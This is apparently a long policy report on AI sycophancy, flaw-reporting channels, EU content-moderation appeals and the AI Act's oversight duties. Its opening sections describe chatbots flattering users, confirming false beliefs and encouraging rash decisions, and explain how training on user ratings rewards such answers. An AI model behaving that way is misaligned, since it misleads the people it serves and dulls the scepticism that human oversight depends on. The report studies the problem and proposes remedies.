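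OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their responses with those of other users. The people who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also just used to train the model. A model trained to earn good ratings will probably earn them, so the test was a poor check on whether the highly rated answers were good.

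Some of OpenAI's expert testers, staff who spend time talking to each new model, said that this one "felt" slightly off. None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

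Testers may often dislike a change in style, so vague unease would be a weak reason to cancel an update, but OpenAI could have delayed this one for a few days and asked the testers to find out what was bothering them. Asking the model to assess some bad plans might have been enough. The testers had noticed part of the problem, but they had no power to hold the release until someone had investigated it.

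OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release checks, and to let problems with a model's behaviour or personality block a release even when trial results look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and to announce even small changes along with their known limitations. It said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training. This change addresses the cause most directly, but it is hard to make because a person can rate an answer in a second, while the results of bad advice may take months to appear.

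### People rate highly what may harm them

Later research suggests that the problem with ratings is not limited to OpenAI. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave someone with false beliefs, replace their moral judgement with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that colleagues are spying on them, or write every message a user sends to a partner.

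Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings for all three risks. The share was also above average when a user had apparently already adopted a false belief. It was well below average when a user appeared to have acted against their own values, probably because such conversations often include expressions of regret. Ratings can therefore reveal harm that users recognise, but they give a false impression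 when users don't know they have been misled.

These results do not prove that people liked the harmful parts. The ratings applied to whole conversations, so a user may have approved of something else Claude did. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more candid reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from other users.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Participants who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. Across this and two related experiments, with 2,405 participants in all, people rated agreeable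 answers 9% to 15% higher in quality.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from participants disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. This matters little for training, because the agreeable answer gets the higher rating either way. Participants often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" or "fair", which suggests many did not realise it was flattering them. Mitchell and colleagues see such results as a threat to oversight, because a pleasant system can make people less sceptical than they need to be to supervise it.

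Training can limit the effect of these preferences. Developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its scores as a reward signal. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much. The preference model did not favour such answers as strongly as the raw ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably screen them out.

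### Sycophancy in newer models

OpenAI withdrew the worst version within days, but milder sycophancy remains common across the industry. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in 390 conversations that might elicit flattery and 110 where some validation was appropriate and the more likely mistake was coldness. The rate of sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight models failed in about half of the conversations or more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had one of the lowest rates, at 27.4%.

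An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy sharply but made the models colder.

| Model | Sycophantic, usual prompt | Sycophantic, accuracy prompt | Cold, usual prompt | Cold, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |

The large drop suggests that these models can give frank answers but often don't by default. A developer could make the accuracy instruction standard, but some users who deserve sympathy would then get a lecture instead.

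How much models have improved on sycophancy depends on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found almost no sycophancy in four current models with simple probes, such as questions with a false premise. But on ten personal questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 validated the user 80% of the time, compared with 30% for people. Ten questions are too few for a precise figure, but the contrast suggests that a model can pass the older tests and still flatter people who ask for personal advice.

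*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models released up to September 2026 on whether their first replies supported or challenged the user. Every model gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones, and there was no significant trend after 2024. First replies may understate the problem, since *FIGS* found that 94% of the failures it recorded came later in the conversation. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's models rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. These differences were small, but they show that a newer model is not necessarily less sycophantic.

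### What a report adds to a rating

Suppose Sam is angry after a meeting and asks ChatGPT whether to resign that night. The chatbot praises his courage, so he gives the answer a thumbs-up and resigns. A month later he regrets resigning, but the rating still counts in favour of the answer. The rating does not include why he liked the advice or how resigning affected him.

A structured report would include the model and the date, what Sam asked, how the chatbot replied and what happened next. If he or a researcher repeated the question, the report could also include the results, for example that ChatGPT encouraged him to resign in eight of ten new conversations, but in only one of ten before the update. OpenAI would learn from a few such reports what was wrong and when it had started, which thousands of ratings might not show.

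*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents a proposal by 34 researchers and other specialists to make such reports routine. A standard form would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, name any policy it breaks, and help the developer decide how urgent it is. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the form should also state how often it appears, because a chatbot may give a bad answer once by chance.

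The proposal would also change how companies treat people who report flaws. Terms of service often forbid the automated testing that researchers need, so companies would promise not to sue anyone who followed published rules. They would accept anonymous reports, keep in touch with whoever reported a flaw while fixing it, and offer rewards for safety flaws as well as security holes. A new coordination centre would pass each report to every company affected, since a flaw in one model often exists in others. The centre would tell the public after allowing time for repairs.

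Longpre told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that people who find a flaw now either email the developer privately, and the report disappears, or shame the company on social media. Publicity worked in GPT-4o's case, but striking or funny faults are more likely to attract it. Journalists may never report on a chatbot that is slightly too agreeable when it advises people about their marriages.

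### Which companies take reports

Leading AI companies now accept reports from outsiders, but usually about a narrow range of problems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve reporting systems, four of which belong to major developers.

| Reporting system | What it covers | Accepts anonymous reports | Allows public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes |
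| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's content report form | Safety incidents | No | No |

The companies HackerOne and Bugcrowd handle reports of software vulnerabilities for other organisations. A vulnerability is a weakness that could lead to harm, usually because an attacker exploits it. Excessive flattery can cause harm without an attacker, so it fits their reporting programmes poorly.

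OpenAI widened its scope in March 2026 with a programme that rewards reports of safety problems. According to OpenAI (2026), the programme covers agents that attackers can hijack or that take harmful actions, leaks of company secrets, and ways around account restrictions, but it does not list sycophancy. OpenAI decides case by case whether to reward reports of other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. A tendency to flatter that builds up over a long conversation might not qualify, because the fix could require retraining the model.

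Other companies offer less. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 AI companies had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that most developers' programmes also exclude jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. However, Anthropic has opened a narrow programme for jailbreaks involving cyberattacks.

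It is much less clear whether companies answer the reports they receive. Longpre and colleagues compared forms and policies but did not study replies. They found little evidence that developers publish reports or share them with competitors. Companies could make this clearer by publishing how many reports they received, how many they answered and what they changed. These reporting channels are mostly voluntary, unlike the incident reports that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. They also differ from appeals, in which people ask someone to reverse a decision that affected them.

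Longpre and colleagues have built a shared reporting system, called FLARE-AI, that would send one report to many recipients. This could save a lot of work, since reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Researchers want short forms, while companies want enough detail to act. Existing forms range from 7 fields to 53, and FLARE-AI requires six answers and offers up to 30. At its launch in July 2026, however, the system was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

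Even an excellent feedback form is useful only if someone notices the problem. GPT-4o changed within two days, so users could compare it with the version they knew, and some of its praise was absurd. If a chatbot had become more flattering over a year, fewer people would have noticed, and those who believed the flattery would have had no reason to complain. Relatives or outside researchers might notice instead. Developers could also ask every new version the same personal questions and have people who weren't being flattered judge the answers.

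## Appeals against automated content removal in the European Union

Social media platforms receive millions of appeals because they remove so many posts, mostly with software. TikTok's European figures for the first half of 2026 show about 104 million removals, 94.1% of them without human review (Social Media Today, 2026).

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, requires platforms to give users reasons for removing their posts, hear their complaints and publish records. Explanation, feedback and monitoring therefore apply to the same decisions, and outsiders can see some of the results. Users can also appeal to an outside body, whereas someone banned from ChatGPT can appeal only to OpenAI. In the first half of 2025, 99% of the platforms' decisions enforced their own terms rather than the law, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital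 Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

### One photograph, from removal to restoration

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes. Facebook removed a picture of a naked person even though the photographer had blurred both nipples, in line with the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta. Up to four steps can follow a removal like this.

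1. **Reasons (Article 17).** Facebook must tell the photographer what it has restricted, which facts it relied on and whether it used automated means. As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) explains, it must also name the law or rule that the post broke, explain why the post falls under it, and describe how to contest the decision.
2. **Public record (Article 24).** Facebook sends this statement, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. It must do so even if the photographer never appeals.
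3. **Complaint (Article 20).** The photographer can ask Facebook to look again. If the complaint shows that the post broke no rule, Facebook must restore it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and Facebook may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means".
4. **Outside review (Article 21).** The photographer can take the dispute to a certified independent body, usually for free, because the platform pays. The body asks for the post and checks whether the platform applied its own rules correctly. Its decision is not binding, but the platform must engage with it in good faith.

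The photographer went to Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, in December 2025. It disagreed with Meta and recommended restoring the picture for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026.

Article 20 leaves open how much human attention each complaint must receive. According to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2024), the wording lets staff supervise the complaint system as a whole instead of examining every complaint. On that reading, software could reject the photographer's complaint while a person watched only the overall results. This would be systemic oversight without real-time oversight, and it would protect poorly against unusual mistakes.

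### Reversal rates

Over the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed almost 50 million of them (30%). The rate was higher in the second half of 2025. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* added up the largest platforms' reports and found 45.3 million complaints with a published outcome, of which 39.1% succeeded. The success rate was 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube.

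Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate", but it is hard to interpret. YouTube may make fewer mistakes than TikTok, or it may be less willing to admit them. The rate also covers only contested decisions, and how often people contest decisions varies greatly. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) is detailed enough to show this variation for posts removed in the EU in the first half of 2025.

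| Rule | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 4% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 14% | 55% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.6 million | 91% | 3% | 94% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 23% | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 21% | 12% |
| All rules | 23.8 million | 81% | 9% | 35% |

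These shares are approximate, because some appeals concerned posts that Facebook had removed earlier. Even so, the number of complaints is a poor guide to where the errors are. Users contested almost a quarter of the removals for bullying and usually lost, but they contested very few of the removals under the cybersecurity rule and nearly always won. This suggests that many of the 1.5 million uncontested cybersecurity removals may have been wrong too, though the people who appealed may have had the best cases.

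### Why appeals need a random audit beside them

Suppose a platform removes a million posts. Users appeal 2% of the removals, or 20,000, and the platform reverses 30% of those, or 6,000. If the platform judged every appeal correctly, 6,000 of the appealed removals were errors, but we still don't know how many of the 980,000 uncontested removals were. The next table shows three possibilities under that assumption.

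| Uncontested removals that were wrong | Hidden errors | Share of all errors that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,900 | 55% |
| 8% | 78,400 | 7% |
| 30% | 294,000 | 2% |

The platform would publish the same appeal figures in all three cases. It cannot apply the 30% reversal rate to everyone whose content was removed, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. It also cannot assume that people who don't appeal agree with the removal, since many will not think a lost comment is worth the trouble.

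A random audit can distinguish the three cases. The platform draws 1,000 of the uncontested removals at random, and trained reviewers judge each one afresh. If they find 80 errors, the estimated error rate is 8%, with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. The platform would then have probably made between 62,000 and 95,000 errors that no appeal had revealed. At five minutes a post, the audit would take one person about two weeks.

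Meta audits its removals by having reviewers label samples of removed content, and a third person may settle disagreements between two others, according to its *Precision* (2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that about one in ten removals was wrongful. By mid-2026, the figure was about 9% on Facebook and 8% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

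Complaints seem to correct only a minority of wrongful removals. In the first half of 2025, the posts Facebook restored after complaints in the EU amounted to 3.3% of those it removed. If one in ten removals was wrong, complaints corrected about a third of the mistakes. This estimate is rough because the audits cover the whole world and a later period.

Meta chooses the samples and employs or hires the people who judge them, so outsiders have to trust the results. The reviewers apply Meta's rules, so they do not count a removal as an error just because the rule is bad. A sample of removed posts also cannot show how much harmful material the software missed. To measure that, reviewers would have to sample the posts it left up.

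Audits cannot replace appeals either. An audit would have helped the Czech photographer only if the picture had been in the sample. A jump in appeals could also reveal a sudden fault within hours, while a quarterly average might hide it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes such a fault, a bug that more than doubled the company's wrongful removals for "a very brief period" in late 2025.

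### Reported accuracy

Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation, and the largest must break them down by language. For the first half of 2025, Meta's indicator was the share of automated actions it later reversed, 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. A platform could score well on this measure simply because few people appealed. Meta concedes that "not all errors are restored" and calls the rate only an approximate guide.

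For Facebook posts alone, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The software may be worse at Maltese, or Maltese speakers may complain more. Separate random audits in each language could settle this, but a general audit would include too few Maltese posts. If 1% of removed posts were in Maltese, a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten.

Since July 2025, a common template has required platforms to report three measures. *Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that are right, *precision* is the share of removals that are right, and *recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software catches. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the results for the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. Facebook reported accuracy of 100%, precision of 96% and recall of 52%.

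These figures can all be true together. For example, if 100 posts in a million break the rules, and a classifier removes 52 of them along with 2 harmless posts, its precision is 96% and its recall is 52%. Its accuracy is 99.995%, because it correctly left 999,898 harmless posts alone. Accuracy is almost useless here, because a platform that removed nothing would still score 99.99%.

Other entries are harder to believe. YouTube reported recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for advertisements, which suggests that it calculated the two figures differently. Three platforms reported results by country instead of by language, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. Facebook's 96% also looks better than the one error in ten that Meta found in its own audits. The 96% covers automated moderation in the EU, while the audits also cover human decisions and other countries, but readers cannot tell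 whether that explains the gap.

### The quality of the public database

The database improved on earlier reports, which gave only totals for periods of six months or more. *Automated Transparency* (2024), an early legal and empirical study, calls the database "revolutionary" for recording individual decisions. In the second half of 2025, the eight largest social media platforms submitted 630 million statements of reasons to the database.

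However, the statements do not include the posts, so researchers cannot judge from the database whether a removal was right. The reasons are often too general to help. Trujillo and colleagues review several studies in which platforms mostly cited a breach of their terms without identifying the provision. From such a statement, the photographer could learn that the picture was removed under the rules on nudity, but not that Facebook had overlooked the blurring.

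The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* explains that the database and the platforms' own reports now use matching categories, so outsiders can compare them. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two and found large gaps. Their comparison below covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
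|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The records of automation are also unreliable. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, but marked no statements in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as free of automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X had acted on the same day that users posted the content. If users received the same information, many did not learn that software had made the decision, although Article 17 entitles them to know.

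Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams within a company prepare its reports and its database records. X had one of the best reports of the eight platforms and by far the worst database records, which suggests neglect more than an inability to produce accurate figures. The Commission could catch much of the bad data by checking files automatically before accepting them.

### Winning by default

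Few people take a dispute outside the platform. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Of the disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. The records of Appeals Centre Europe suggest an explanation for this high rate other than poor judgement by the platforms.

Appeals Centre Europe made 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026, and 88% favoured the user. In 7,378 cases, the user won by default because the platform had not supplied the content. When Appeals Centre Europe could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, including in complaints about harmful posts that platforms had left up. For removed posts alone, it disagreed in 52% of nearly 600 cases. That rate is a poor guide to removals in general, because only determined users take an appeal this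 far.

When a platform does not supply the disputed content, the user wins by default. This often does little for the user, because nobody has assessed the case on its merits and the platform is free to ignore the decision. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts, but platforms supplied the content for fewer than 150. It says that platforms sometimes claim they cannot find a post even when the user has given all the agreed details.

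Platforms differ widely in how often they comply with dispute bodies' recommendations. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. TikTok ended up handling content as User Rights recommended in almost 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms in about 13%. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of disputes with TikTok and under 7% of those with Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which has an interest in a larger role for such bodies, but that interest does not explain the gap between the two companies.

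### What a successful appeal changes

Whether a successful appeal helps the user may depend on how quickly the post is restored. Facebook and Instagram took a median of 0.9 hours to decide complaints from users whose content or accounts they had restricted. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average. A photographer's portfolio may lose little in 65 days, but a post about a demonstration the following Saturday would be useless by then.

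A reversal can also protect other people if it changes the software. Facebook uses matching software to remove copies of posts that Meta has listed as breaking its rules. If Meta listed a post by mistake, the software repeats the mistake with every copy. Meta monitors how often appeals succeed and re-examines an entry when the rate looks abnormal. Deleting a mistaken entry would protect everyone who later posted the same picture, including people who would never have appealed.

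For a classifier that judges new posts, a single reversal is only one more example. If Meta sees an abnormal pattern, it may check a sample of the classifier's recent decisions or retire the classifier. The company does not report how often it does either, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 50 million reversals led to a lasting fix.

People who never appeal depend on such repairs. Some do not know that they can appeal, and Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms have made no progress in telling users about dispute bodies. Its own forms are available in only seven languages. When a platform leaves harmful content up, campaign groups can act for others because anyone can see the content. Three such groups brought more than 1,000 of the hate-speech disputes that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed, and it found against the platforms in 68% of them. Groups cannot do this for a removed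 post that only its author knows about. Appeals come only from people who choose to respond, as did the ratings that helped make GPT-4o flatter its users.

### Cost, abuse and enforcement

Having a person review every complaint would be expensive but possible for TikTok. It decided 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025 and had about 3,700 moderators for the EU. If they had reviewed every complaint, each would have handled about 34 per working day, which would take nearly three hours at five minutes per complaint. TikTok had 6,354 moderators in October 2024, so its capacity partly reflects its own staffing choices.

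Disputes taken to outside bodies are too rare to be a serious expense for platforms. Even at €500 each, the 14,989 disputes would have cost about €7.5 million in total, divided among some of the world's largest companies. Platforms could reduce this cost by correcting clear mistakes as soon as a dispute arrives, as they did in 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights.

Abuse is a more serious concern, because people can file complaints faster than anyone can read them. Under Article 23 of the DSA, platforms suspend people who repeatedly make manifestly unfounded complaints. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, and YouTube imposed 1.52 million of them. YouTube also decided about 7 million complaints and reversed its original decision in fewer than one in ten. It may attract an unusual number of spammers, or it may be too quick to call a complaint unfounded.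 A random audit of the rejected complaints would help to show which, and the case for one is strong because a platform can suspend the people who would otherwise report its mistakes.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly outside audit of their compliance with the law. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that only 6% of auditors' opinions on individual duties were negative. Negative opinions were most common for content moderation duties, especially complaint handling. The auditors' methods varied, and they gave no overall opinion for Facebook and Instagram because the Commission had so many investigations open.

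The Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's mechanisms for challenging moderation decisions breach the DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. A final decision could force Meta to make appeals easier. To learn how many wrongful removals still go uncontested, the Commission would also have to request random samples of removals, drawn by someone other than the platform and large enough to judge each language separately.

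## The EU AI Act's duties of oversight, logging, explanation and reporting

The EU's AI Act sets rules on logging, human oversight, monitoring, incident reporting, complaints and explanations for AI systems that influence who gets a job, a loan or a university place. It entered into force in August 2024, but in July 2026 the EU postponed many of these rules, so there is little evidence yet of how they work.

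Suppose a logistics company in Vienna receives 400 applications for a dispatcher job. Software scores each applicant's CV and recorded interview, then ranks the applicants, and the hiring manager reads the top 20 applications. One applicant, Amina, ranks 212th because the software transcribed her accented German badly.

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as evaluating job applicants. A provider can claim an exemption for a tool with a minor role, such as sorting files into folders, but not for one that profiles people. A tool that scores job applicants profiles them, so it can't be exempted this way.

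### What the provider must build

Article 12 requires the tool to record events automatically throughout its life. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that these logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but that the Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those systems must log the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the match.

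A hiring tool's log could therefore show that the manager approved a shortlist at 14:05 but not that she opened only 20 applications. Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on an EU forum, distinguishes documenting that oversight occurred from showing what it looked like. The second would require a record of what the reviewer saw and which model version produced it. In Amina's case, the record should also include the faulty transcript.

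Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the tool's accuracy, any known circumstances that may lower it and, "when appropriate", how it performs for particular groups. If the provider's engineers know that the software handles accents badly, the provider has to tell the employer. This should help close the responsibility gap between provider and employer.

Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a page of its online edition of the Act, the system must enable the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

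- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it safely to a halt.

The Act does not specify how many errors an overseer should catch. Being aware of automation bias may not help overseers much, since the developers who knew of security or privacy problems with coding agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review.

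Ranking also makes oversight harder because the manager never opens 380 of the applications, including Amina's. She may override any score, but she has no reason to question Amina's. Suppose 30 of those 380 applicants are as good as the people on the shortlist. If the manager also read 20 of the 380 at random, she would have an 82% chance of finding at least one of the 30, and so learn that the ranking was missing good people. Article 14 allows this check but does not specifically require it.

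The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them would wrongly confirm 40% of false matches, 16% would get past both if they judged independently, but 40% would if the second person simply followed the first. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

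### What the employer must do

Under Article 26, the employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. If the employer has reason to think the tool poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

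"Support" ought to include time, but the Act sets no minimum. At five minutes each, the manager needs less than two hours to read the 20 shortlisted applications and about 33 hours to read all 400. Paying for 33 hours of reading would cancel most of the benefit of the software, so the employer's realistic options are to have the manager read only the shortlist or the shortlist and a sample of the rest.

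The 2026 amendment weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff understood AI well enough. They must now support the development of that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires trained overseers for high-risk systems.

The amendment also makes it easier for employers to look for discrimination. Checking whether a tool marks down people of a certain ethnic origin requires knowing the applicants' origins, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Deployers are now allowed, but not required, to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

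### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance after sale. Some faults become visible only in data from many employers. Suppose 10 of the 400 applicants have a strong accent and the manager shortlists none of them. With 20 places for 400 people, a fair ranking would produce the same result about 60% of the time. But if 50 employers had the same result, the provider would see that none of 500 such applicants had been shortlisted, when fair rankings would have shortlisted about 25.

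The provider can make this comparison only if employers send it the data, and the Act does not specify which figures they must share. The Act originally required the Commission to impose a template for monitoring plans. The amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The article also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

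| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider that needs more time may submit an incomplete first report. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authorities have seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

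These deadlines suit sudden failures better than unfair rankings. If the tool discriminated unlawfully against people with Amina's background, that could be a serious incident, but her low rank alone would not reveal it. The reporting period may not start until someone compares many applicants. A provider that never made this comparison might never have anything to report, although it would probably be breaching Article 72.

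Under the AI Act, providers of medical devices need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If software for head scans missed a haemorrhage, the separate reporting rules for medical devices would apply.

### Complaints and explanations

Amina can complain under Article 85 to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach may complain. A trade union could therefore combine complaints from many applicants. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not require it to decide Amina's case or reopen her application. This makes a complaint weaker than an appeal under the Digital Services Act, which can restore a removed social media post.

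Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation from the employer. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the explanation covers the AI system's role in the procedure and the "main elements" of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a listed high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure, and other laws can create further exceptions.

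Article 86 can cover decisions that are only partly automated, unlike the GDPR right behind the credit-score cases, so it could help Amina even if the manager had read her application and relied on the score only in part. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, which is one reason given in an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc for expecting its practical effect to be limited.

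The employer could truthfully tell Amina that software had ranked her 212th and that the manager had read the first 20 applications. She would then know that no one had considered hers, but not why her score was low. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, the employer should also give her the transcript, where she would see the error at once. Article 86 does not make clear whether the employer must do so.

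### The new timetable

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed the dates. The dates below are for new systems in Annex III, such as hiring tools.

| Duty | Who bears it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, instructions and design for oversight (Articles 12–14) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Trained overseers and monitoring in use (26) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
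| Monitoring after sale and incident reports (72, 73) | Provider | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| Receiving complaints (85) | Authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| Explanation of a decision (86) | Deployer | 2 August 2026, on paper |

The postponed duties apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Machinery will instead follow its own safety law, and the Commission must add matching requirements to that law by the same date.

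The only rules for high-risk systems that the amendment postponed are those in the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 72, 73, 85 and 86 are in Chapter IX, so they keep the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. *Article 73*, on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives that date for incident reports.

Even so, Amina probably cannot use Article 86 yet. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. Article 111 is another obstacle because it exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts operators of today's hiring tools from the whole Act except its prohibitions, so they would not have to report incidents or explain decisions. A court might read it more narrowly, since lawmakers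 chose not to postpone Article 86.

People can already use Article 85 to complain about breaches of rules in force. If the software had also inferred Amina's emotions from her voice, for example, she could complain now, because the Act has banned most emotion recognition in the workplace since February 2025, and the Commission's guidelines extend this ban to recruitment.

The exemption for older systems could last well beyond 2027 because it covers a type and model, not just individual copies. A provider that first sells its tool in November 2027 could still sell the same design to new employers in 2030 without meeting the oversight requirements. Even exempt systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are meant for public authorities. For tools sold to private employers, the exemption may discourage repairs, because a redesign that fixed the transcription of accented speech could bring the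 tool under the full set of duties.

### Missing standards and guidance

The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. These standards turn general requirements into procedures and tests. If a provider follows one that the EU has formally recognised, authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. Without these standards, providers and the authorities that can fine them have to guess what "effectively overseen" means.

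The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk rules once standards and other support were available, or by a final deadline at the latest. The amendment sets fixed dates instead. Companies and applicants therefore know when the duties will start, but the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

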